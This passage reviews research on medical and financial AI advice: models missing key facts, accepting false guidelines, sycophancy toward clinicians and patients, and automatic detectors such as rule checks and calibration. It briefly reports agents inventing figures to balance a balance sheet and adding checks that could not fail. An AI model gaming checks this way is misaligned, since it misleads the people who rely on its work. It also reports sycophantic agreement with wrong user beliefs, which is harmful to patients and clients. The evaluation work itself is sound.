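In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested how models handle incomplete patient histories. They simulated a thousand patients, spread equally across 33 causes of headache and facial pain, and took each patient's key symptoms from standard diagnostic criteria. A language model phrased the patients' answers in different styles, from terse to rambling. A full history covered 40 features, while the least complete transcripts contained only eight. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read each transcript, listed possible diagnoses and made decisions about scans, a lumbar puncture, two drugs and follow-up.

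With the full history, GPT-5.2 included the true diagnosis in 97.5% of its lists and GPT-5-mini in 84.9%. Both models were much less safe with the thin histories.

| | Full history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: declined to decide about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5-mini: declined to decide about a test | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2: unsafe follow-up in an emergency | 7.0% | 42.9% |
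| GPT-5-mini: unsafe follow-up in an emergency | 9.3% | 54.8% |

*Unsafe follow-up means self-care or a routine appointment for a condition that threatens life or sight.*

Auger and Scott counted how often a model chose "inappropriate to decide" instead of recommending for or against a test; they did not ask the models how confident they were. The share of "inappropriate to decide" answers rose only slightly as the models were given fewer facts. GPT-5.2 listed about 5.3 diagnoses per patient whether it had eight facts or forty, although a doctor with less information should usually consider more possibilities. GPT-5-mini recommended codeine, an opioid that doctors generally avoid for headaches, in 9.5% of cases with a full history and 21.7% of cases with the least detailed history.

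The time of onset is a clear example of a high-value fact, because whether a suspected subarachnoid haemorrhage calls for a lumbar puncture depends on whether twelve hours have passed since it began. When the transcript left out the onset time, the models still gave a definite yes or no. In haemorrhage cases where a lumbar puncture was due, both models advised against it every time they had 40% of the history or less, even when they had listed haemorrhage as a possibility. This result rests on a dozen patients at most, because only about thirty in the whole set had the condition. The follow-up results are more reliable, since the percentages imply about 42 emergencies at each level of information.

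The test was harsh in that the models read fixed transcripts, could not ask questions, and could not choose "find out more" as a follow-up. They could still give a cautious answer by choosing urgent review or the emergency department. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Blood cancer in three rounds

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models the chance to order tests instead of guessing. Their benchmark, OncoRounds, consists of 20 difficult blood-cancer cases that a haematologist wrote from scratch and other specialists reviewed. Each case has three rounds. In the outpatient round, a model can request blood counts and bedside imaging. The hospital round adds biopsies and further imaging, and the final round adds genetic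 results and details of earlier treatment. At each turn, the model either requests one item or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The overall score is the average of its marks for these three answers, with half marks for partly correct ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models did best on the diagnosis, averaging 66.6%, and worst on the alternative diagnoses, averaging 43.6%. Specialists disagree about which alternatives to list, so the score for alternatives is the least reliable of the three.

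| | Outpatient | Hospital | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

*Averages across models for each round of a case.*

The fall in the final round matters most, because the choice of treatment often depends on the cancer's genetic subtype. Several models showed premature closure. They requested one or two items and then committed to an answer without reading the genetic results, even though another request would have used only one more turn. The benchmark's format may explain some of the shortfall. Only 58.8% of requests produced any data, since many were invalid or came too early, and the benchmark stopped a run after too many wrong requests.

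Models that obtained more of the available data tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.69, so differences in data gathering could account for about half of the variation in accuracy between models. A stronger model may both request more and reason better, though, so this doesn't prove that more requests would raise a given model's score. A direct test would be to give the same models every result and measure how much they improve.

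Early mistakes often persisted. In 323 runs, the model's first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and the model reached the fully correct diagnosis by the final round in 34.4% of them. In another 307 runs, the model started with the correct diagnosis, but 50.8% of these "deteriorated" by the end, mostly because the model failed to name the exact subtype that the final round required, rather than because the extra information misled it.

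One patient, for example, had myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, which then became acute myeloid leukaemia. The models typically named the first disease in the first round and correctly moved to the second by the last. Full marks also required the official subcategory, the pattern of chromosome damage and the risk group. Of the 29 models that began this case correctly, 26 ended it with a "deteriorated" diagnosis. In a different case, where the main diagnosis was clear from the start and later tests only added detail, none of 30 models did. Across all cases, the share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the last. The recovery rate of 34.4% would also look better if naming the broad disease were enough in the final round, but a haematologist needs more detail than that to choose the right drug.

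The best models did much better than the average. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, whereas Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of fourteen. Braitsch and colleagues think that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, partly because many models gave good written reasoning and still reached wrong diagnoses. But newer models scored higher in the study's data, and these recovery rates hardly suggest a fixed limit. The study has no scores from doctors, so it can't show how many of these errors a human specialist would avoid.

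### Tests and advice that a model leaves out

An error of omission is a failure to recommend or do something necessary, such as a test. The NOHARM benchmark measures how often such failures could cause harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 cases from written questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a scale from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. An error counts as severe only if all three agreed that the wrong choice could do severe harm.

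The latest version of the study, with tests up to June 2026, found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In an earlier version, the highest rate was 22.2% and omissions made up 76.6% of errors, so the main finding held as the team added newer models. Tools that search medical references before answering had the lowest rates of severe errors.

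Not all of these omissions are failures to look for missing facts. Many concern counselling or follow-up, which a model might leave to the doctor who asked the question. Wu and colleagues also found that their AI grader was very strict, often marking an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. General-purpose models did better with prompts that encouraged complete answers, so some omissions probably came from brevity. The team also added details to unclear cases, so NOHARM tests whether a model recommends the right investigations more than whether it notices a gap in the history.

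An incomplete answer can also be better than none. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any tested model's. Even the weakest model's advice might be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, provided nobody treats it as complete.

### When patients supply the facts

Members of the public have the added difficulty that they often don't know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told the others to use any source they liked.

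| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The gap doesn't come only from questions the models failed to ask. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models often named the right condition during the conversation, but participants left it out of their final answers. Even on their own, with the complete scenario, the models chose the right place to send the patient only 56.3% of the time.

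All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now. Bean and colleagues' more lasting finding is that neither medical knowledge benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted the failures that occurred with real people.

Simulated patients can be misleading because researchers often build them from finished medical records. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) measured how much such records reveal about the diagnosis. A simple program based on word counts predicted the diagnosis from the patient's history alone in 55.9% of cases, against 36.8% when it had only the main complaint. Removing words that named a diagnosis made almost no difference. Some of the advantage is fair, since a patient who already has cancer would usually say so. But a doctor who writes up a history after the tests knows which details turned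 out to matter, and an agent that receives those details has less to find out. *MedClarify* (2026) instead hid one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms or laboratory results, from complete cases, and the diagnostic accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell.

### Does a structured interview help?

The best evidence that models can gather information well comes from *SymptomAI*, a Google study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited Fitbit app users who wanted to discuss their own symptoms, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. Each person was randomly assigned to one of five versions of a Gemini-based system. One version let the user lead, as consumer chatbots generally do. The other four had to interview the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and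 what made them worse, and two chose their own questions.

The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the version that let the user lead, with accuracy defined as having the right diagnosis among the top five. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the model mainly needed an instruction to keep asking before it answered, and did not need a doctor's list of questions.

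Sivanathan and colleagues argue that training rewards models for continuing a text plausibly and pleasing the user, and that neither goal reflects how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary scan. Even if they are right, a short change to the instructions can make models considerably better at looking for missing information, which weakens the claim that they lack the ability to do so. The wording matters, though. In *MediQ*, a study they also cite, prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. Asking more questions can lower accuracy if the questions are poorly chosen or the model handles the answers badly.

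SymptomAI's results have limits too. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and the researchers could not independently confirm what they had been told. In a sample of 517 cases, the system's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians, but the clinicians only read the conversations and could not ask questions. The comparison therefore shows that the system interpreted the transcripts better, but not whether it would have conducted a better interview.

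The study also measured accuracy across the illnesses that Fitbit users happened to report, most of which were presumably not emergencies. A system could improve its average accuracy by recognising more colds and sinus infections while still missing the rare bleed. A low rate of missed emergencies among people who don't volunteer the warning signs would support autonomous triage, but Breda and colleagues did not set out to measure that rate.

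### Investment research without a fixed set of documents

An analyst screening the market faces a similar problem but has no patient to question. Suppose a fund wants to identify every listed American company with a significant robotics business. No single filing contains all of them, and a report that leaves out the best candidate can look as polished as one that includes it. Because the value of information applies here too, the analyst should keep searching as long as another search has a reasonable chance of changing the shortlist.

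Looking for missing information was the hardest kind of work in Samaya's FrontierFinance benchmark. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of all criteria, and Samaya's own system met 56.0%. The best system scored only 33% on questions that required screening for companies or investment ideas, and 39% on questions about whole industries or the economy.

Zhang and colleagues recorded where the evidence for each criterion could be found, and their records help explain the difficulty. For questions that only require extracting financial data, 59% of the criteria depend on filings with the US securities regulator, so an agent can start there. Screening questions draw on market data, regulatory records, news and professional judgement, and no single source accounts for more than 29% of the criteria, so the agent first has to work out where to look.

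More searching did not reliably help. GPT 5.6 Sol made 46.3 tool calls per question and Fable 5 made 16.6, yet Fable 5 scored slightly higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost as many calls as Fable 5 but met 30.5% of the criteria. This is compatible with OncoRounds, where the useful measure was the share of the available data that a model obtained, and repeated searches that return the same document do not increase that share.

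Fable 5 also relied on memory for some web addresses, which can waste effort. In about a quarter of its attempts to open a web page, it went to a site that none of its earlier searches had returned. These attempts failed more often than those that followed a search result. A human analyst who knows the regulator's web address by heart also saves time by skipping the search, but usually notices when the address is wrong.

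A defensible list lowers the screening score if it differs from the rubric's. The limit of 200 tool calls and five minutes per run may also lower the score, and a firm could raise that limit. But extra effort may bring only small gains. When Zhang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of three models above the default, the scores improved little, and GPT 5.6 Sol's fell slightly.

### Money advice for consumers

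People who ask a chatbot about savings or insurance often omit facts that would change the advice. The British consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without saying that the customer lived in the UK. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all included some information that would not have helped a British customer. Insurance products, tax rates and pension rules differ between countries, so asking where the customer lives is very useful and takes little effort.

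Answers can also be incomplete when the question is clear. The technology company Saturn put 121 money questions to current models from four product families. An answer passed only if it included every necessary figure, rule, warning and deadline. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the models passed 43% of the time on average, and only 12% on hard questions with interacting tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time. More than half of the failures were omissions, including missing figures, limits and deadlines. Saturn sells software to financial advisers, so it benefits when consumer chatbots look bad, and its standard fails an answer for a single missing item. The test also doesn't show whether the models would have asked a customer for more details.

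Because chatbots rarely lead the conversation, the quality of their advice depends on the person asking. MIT Sloan (2026) reported that prompts from more financially literate people and those with AI experience produced advice that led to higher wealth in simulations. People who know less about money got worse advice in this study, although they have the most to gain from an adviser who asks the right questions.

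Even when a model has collected the relevant facts, it may ignore them. A suitable investment has to match both a client's willingness to take risks and their ability to absorb a loss. Suppose two clients each have $50,000 and say they are comfortable with risk. One is saving for retirement in thirty years, and the other needs the money for a house deposit next spring. If the market falls by 30%, the first has decades to recover, but the second may no longer be able to buy the house. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their advice mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely disregarded the rest of the profile. Web search reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

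A smaller test found something similar with vulnerable customers. Stuff's *Ever used or thought of using artificial intelligence (AI) for financial advice?* reports that researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity three cases, including a pregnant woman whose partner did not share money and a single parent whose cousin had recommended cryptocurrency. The researchers stated the vulnerabilities explicitly, but the chatbots did not respond to them appropriately and sometimes gave advice that could have made the harm worse. *What could possibly go wrong*, apparently the academic version of this research, adds that Perplexity often told users to seek professional advice but gave little detail. Three cases are too few to show how common such failures are, but because the chatbots failed even when they had the relevant information, a longer questionnaire would not be a complete solution.

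Asking a follow-up question can help when a client's answers are inconsistent. People who fill in the same risk questionnaire twice often give different answers, and *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that this shifted a model's recommendations by 10 to 16 points, with the largest swings for young clients. In a scripted test, a single follow-up question with a clear reply steadied every model's recommendations when a new answer conflicted with an earlier one or with the client's circumstances. The question also let the models respond fully to a change in preference once the client confirmed it. The study did not measure whether the steadier advice was better for the client, and real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted ones.

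## Accepting false or slanted information

A follow-up question can resolve a conflict between a client's answers, but a false statement often contradicts nothing else in the file. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that a wrong diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. A model that relies on such a note can reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

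### Changing one feature of a case

Researchers study this weakness with perturbation experiments. They record a model's answer to a case, then change one feature of the input and run the case again. They either add something false, such as an invented guideline, or change a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's gender. Because nothing else changes, that feature must be responsible if the answers shift consistently over many cases.

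In one example from *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model chose the correct way to manage a melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers then added a false threshold in the style of official guidance, and the model switched to the wrong option that the threshold supported.

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) includes an arithmetic problem in which a store sells apples at $2 each and Maria buys five on Monday and three on Tuesday. GPT-5.1 correctly worked out a total of $16. But the prompt also contained a wrong answer, 19, so the model attributed the extra $3 to a "standard shopping bag fee" that the problem never mentions, and answered 19. Agents made the same kind of error when they invented figures to make a balance sheet balance.

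### Invented details and false rules

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. When given no warning, six models, including GPT-4o, elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. These rates measure acceptance of false information more than harm, since a model could discuss a fictitious test and still recommend the right treatment.

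MedMisBench measures whether false information changes a model's final answer. It contains 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, with a false sentence supporting each wrong option. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, some at two levels of reasoning. Adding one false sentence cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, mostly to the option the sentence supported.

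Models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers when a false claim appeared to come from an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, and 65.2% when it had no stated source, but only 18.5% when it came from the patient. Invented exceptions to treatment rules caused far more errors than irrelevant details did. When the researchers supplied a sentence for every option, including a true one for the right answer, accuracy recovered to 70.5%, although models still abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers.

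More reasoning did not reliably help.

| | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

*Share of originally correct answers that each model abandoned after reading one false sentence.*

Following an official-looking rule can be reasonable. A junior doctor who reads that a hospital protocol forbids a drug would probably comply or ask a colleague, but the models had to pick an option without asking anyone. The benchmark has no scores from doctors on the altered questions. A panel of clinicians, medical students and researchers checked 89 items and found that the original answer clearly remained correct in only 84.3% of them, so some of the models' switches may have been defensible.

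The same panel judged that 38.2% of 89 model responses gave a wrong answer, relied on the false claim and had the potential to cause serious harm. That figure is not the rate of harm across the benchmark, because wrong answers were overrepresented in the sample, at 84% or more compared with 62% overall.

A model can be misled without false evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared MedMisBench's fabricated medical claims with a bare statement that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the bare statement. In a subset of the questions, 87% of its visible answers after the bare statement did not mention the statement, and 61% of those answers chose the option it named. A reviewer who read only the answer would often be unable to tell where it came from.

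### Opinions from doctors and patients

Doctors who consult a model often tell it what they suspect. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such opinions using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 variants, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each variant analysed the case first without a clinician's notes, then with notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. Expert notes included the right diagnosis, while misleading notes imitated a doctor who had missed it and proposed next steps that could delay care or harm the patient.

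With expert notes, the models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of this gain was probably copying. With misleading notes, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. The models repeated harmful next steps from the notes more often than the average drop suggests. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once in twenty runs per case, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings.

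Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, whether or not the user is right. Lopez and colleagues found a drawback to the obvious remedy, a model that holds its ground. In their study, a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one when the model was right.

| | Accepted a correct argument | Accepted a wrong argument |
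|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

*Share of simulations in which the model changed its diagnosis.*

Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead and much harder to correct. A doctor who has spotted a real mistake may have to overrule the model, because arguing with it will often fail.

Patients' mistaken beliefs about their diagnosis can also mislead models. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who favoured a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever supported it. On 1,273 exam cases, six models were 7 to 39 percentage points less accurate with these patients than with neutral ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing among four options.

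Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's theory, and they take this as a sign of conformity. This is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy, because with three wrong options a third of random errors would match anyway, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the most tempting option as the patient's theory.

Newer models seem to resist a user's opinion better than GPT-4o did, but this improvement does not extend to false rules. Misleading notes had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, abandoned about two-thirds of its correct answers on MedMisBench. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

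### Tone, gender and language

Some inputs are slanted but contain nothing false. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how five models and ten physicians judged whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

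On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the cases were rewritten so that the patient used more colourful language, accuracy fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o and about 16 for Qwen2.5-32B. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse.

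Because a rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, Gourabathina and colleagues separately analyzed the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability is partly a result of this selection, which excluded cases where their majority recommendation changed. The models' losses are still informative, but all five models are old.

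Changing only the language has a smaller effect. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 cases in French and English. Four scored 0.4 to 0.9 points lower in French on an 18-point scale. The fifth, OpenAI's o3, one of the two newest models tested, showed no overall difference.

### Does training for agreement explain the errors?

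Lopez and colleagues blame much of this behaviour on training designed for consumer chatbots. Sivanathan and colleagues similarly argue that a tendency to believe and agree with users suits a general assistant but is dangerous in triage, where a patient may insist that a serious symptom is just stress.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They retrained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, on conversations with the replies rewritten in a warmer style. The error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four tests, the retrained models' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the originals'. The gap widened to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness.

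Retraining alone does not explain the decline, because three of the models were also retrained on cold, concise replies, and the change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Most of the warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, so a standard test could miss the problem. But the warm replies included validating language, so the training may have taught the models to agree as well as to be friendly.

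The experiment shows that training for warmth can cause sycophancy, but it can't be the only cause, since the original models also made more errors when users stated wrong beliefs. A tendency to please people also doesn't explain why false guidelines were so much more persuasive than patients' claims in MedMisBench. Another likely cause is that models treat statements in the input as true unless something marks them as doubtful. This is appropriate for exam questions but works poorly for medical records, which can contain errors.

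Uncertainty about the answer also affects whether a model accepts a suggestion. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models gave in to a suggestion more often when their original answer was wrong, and written reasoning protected correct answers better than incorrect ones.

### Which remedies helped

Most remedies reduced the errors without eliminating them.

| Study | Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
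|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Warning in the prompt | Invented details elaborated, average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Web search | Correct answers abandoned by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| Lopez and colleagues | Majority vote over 20 runs | Potentially fatal suggestions repeated, average of 21 variants | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The warning, a single line according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, cut GPT-4o's rate of accepting false information from 53% to 23%. A similar warning on MedMisBench improved results by only 10 to 14 points. Making the output less random did not significantly help in Omar and colleagues' study.

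Search is promising because it lets a model check a supposed rule against an outside source. But Zhou and colleagues tested it on only 93 difficult questions, and even with search, the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers.

The result overstates the benefit of majority voting because the 32.1% counts every suggestion that appeared in at least one of twenty runs. A doctor who ran the model once would see fewer. Voting also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

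A simpler option is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. With misleading notes, GPT-5 without reasoning listed the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% on its own, and adding a statement of uncertainty eliminated this difference. The statement also preserved the benefit of expert notes, so a hospital could add it automatically, even for doctors who feel sure. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

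Zuo and colleagues found little benefit from prompts. Most models gained much more, 10 to 39 points, when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis. They attribute the gains to separating the conversation from the diagnosis, but o1-mini may have been better at diagnosis. A fairer test would also have o1-mini conduct the conversation.

### Slanted input in finance

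There is much less evidence from finance. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Writer, tested agents on financial tasks. Performance fell only slightly or modestly when users disputed or contradicted the right answer, but most models failed when the input included user preferences that conflicted with the right answer. An investor who expresses enthusiasm for a company could therefore mislead an agent more than one who openly disputes a number.

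Those tests measure how agents respond to pressure from users, not to optimistic language from management or an altered figure in a filing. Researchers could test the effect of management's language by giving an agent two sets of accounts for the earlier buyout example. The figures would be identical, but the one-off gain would be labelled "exceptional" in the first set and "recurring licence income" in the second. A careful analyst would check whether the gain appeared in earlier years and reach the same result both times. An agent that relied on the label would estimate a return of 11% from the first set and 15% from the second.

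Errors can also pass from one model to another. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems with a wrong answer in the prompt. When that answer and its justification came from another model's genuine mistake, performance fell by a relative 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of wrong suggestion. This is a concern for a bank that has one agent check another's work, because the checking agent will read this kind of plausible mistake.

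### When the reviewer supplied the slant

Human review has a related problem if the model's input included the reviewer's opinion. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right in 80% of cases, their errors are independent, and they choose the same wrong diagnosis whenever both are wrong. They then agree in 68% of cases, and about 6% of those agreements are wrong. If the doctor instead states an opinion first, and the model adopts it in half the cases where the two would have disagreed, whether or not the doctor is right, they agree in 84% of cases, and about 14% of those agreements are wrong.

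| | Model works alone | Model sees the doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 80% | 80% |
| Doctor and model agree | 68% | 84% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 6% | 14% |
| Doctor is wrong and the model disagrees | 16% | 8% |

The model is exactly as accurate as before, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. But it now contradicts the doctor in half as many of the cases where the doctor is wrong. It agrees with the doctor more often, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right. A reviewer who supplied the slanted input therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the answer.

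For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's diagnosis before entering the doctor's own. This keeps the model's first answer independent, but the model loses the benefit of expert notes, and the doctor may defer to a wrong answer. A second reviewer helps only if that person has another source of information, such as the original biopsy report or bank statement, which could show that a note is wrong. A reviewer who has only the same mistaken note will find that the output matches it.

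## How wrong answers are detected automatically

Software can screen a model's output before anyone acts on it. A good detector finds most of the wrong outputs and flags few of the correct ones. The four main kinds of detector use different evidence, so they fail in different ways.

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Values a program can read, such as a dose or two account totals | Pass or fail | Errors that nobody has written a rule for |
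| Confidence | The model's probability for its own answer | A score to compare with a threshold | Confident mistakes |
| Reasoning trace | The model's written working | A judgement of whether the steps are sound | Sound steps from incomplete facts, or working that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer |
| AI grader | The output, often with a rubric | A score or a list of errors | Overrated work, false alarms, and errors that the grader would make too |

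### Fixed rules

A rule check applies a fixed test, so the same input always gives the same result. A reconciliation compares two records of the same money, such as a ledger and a bank statement, and a balance test compares assets with liabilities plus equity. Prescribing software can compare an order with a table of maximum doses, the patient's recorded allergies, or a list of dangerous drug combinations.

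A failed check can also point to the cause. If someone enters $5,400 as $4,500, the totals differ by $900. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a gap divisible by nine, so an accountant who finds such a gap looks for swapped digits first.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors in financial documents that show the limits of rule-based checks. A simple rule can reject the date 30 February. It is harder to catch "price-to-book ratio" written in place of "price-to-earnings ratio", because both terms are real. In another example, the text of a report gives growth as 10.9%, but a later table gives it as 5.7%. A program can easily compare the two numbers, but only once something has recognised that they describe the same quantity.

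Medical rules have similar gaps. A limit of 4 grams of paracetamol a day stops an order for 40 grams but allows a normal dose of the wrong drug. An interaction check covers the drugs in the record, so it can't warn about one the patient buys at a pharmacy and never mentions.

A model's output can satisfy a rule and still be wrong. For example, agents have invented figures to make a balance sheet balance and added checks that could not fail. A firm can make this harder by running its checks in separate software that the agent cannot edit. It can also flag large amounts in lines such as "other liabilities", though a smaller or better-labelled invented figure would still pass.

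Some checks that look like rules actually depend on a model's judgement. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an experimental hospital agent that screens its own drug orders. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, it rejected two related antibiotics, ceftriaxone and cefazolin, because a model scored the risk of a problem with each at 0.5 or higher. It then accepted metronidazole with ciprofloxacin. Such a check might recognise a risky drug that is missing from the hospital's table, but it might also miss one that is listed there, so a hospital that wants the certainty of a rule needs the table as well.

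### Calibration

Where no rule applies, a detector can use the model's own confidence, most simply by asking the model for it. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models state a confidence from 0 to 100% for their answers to 1,965 medical questions. A program can instead read the probability the model assigns to each option, or run the model several times and count how often the answers agree.

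Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c.

The table below shows three invented models that give the same 1,000 answers but state different confidence.

| Answers | Correct | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence | Model C's confidence |
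|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 380 (95%) | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| 300 | 240 (80%) | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| 300 | 180 (60%) | 60% | 90% | 80% |

Model A is well calibrated and Model B is overconfident. Model C is also well calibrated, since 800 of its 1,000 answers are right, but its confidence does not help identify the 200 wrong ones. A detector therefore needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Model B's confidence meets this requirement even though its numbers are too high. A hospital that had checked enough of Model B's answers could learn to read "95%" as 80%, but no such correction would make Model C's confidence useful.

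Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Models A and B both score 0.74, and Model C scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

### Do models know when they are unsure?

Studies published in 2025 found that models were seriously overconfident. Griot and others (2025), as summarised by Sivanathan and colleagues, tested whether models recognise the limits of their medical knowledge. When missing information made a question unanswerable, almost none of the models noticed, and they answered with full confidence.

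They also cite McCoy and others (2025), who tested how models revise a judgement when new information arrives. Leading models did worse than attending physicians, were systematically overconfident, and rarely answered that the new information made no difference. This last tendency is a problem for any detector based on confidence, because a model that reacts to irrelevant information may become more or less confident for no good reason.

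Asking a model whether it is certain may not help. According to the same review, Kumaran and others (2026) found that models tend to favour an answer once they have committed to it, but overcorrect when someone challenges them. The confidence they express can therefore depend on how the conversation went as well as on the evidence.

In a more encouraging recent study, *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), an agent managed simulated acute-care patients from start to finish, and its confidence was well calibrated. However, the simulation had only four scenarios, too few to show whether the agent's confidence is also well calibrated on rare conditions.

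### Selective answering

In selective answering, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and a person handles the other cases. A higher threshold means fewer errors among the answers that go out but more work for people. For Model A, the trade-off looks like this:

| Threshold | Cases the model answers | Wrong answers among them | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 |
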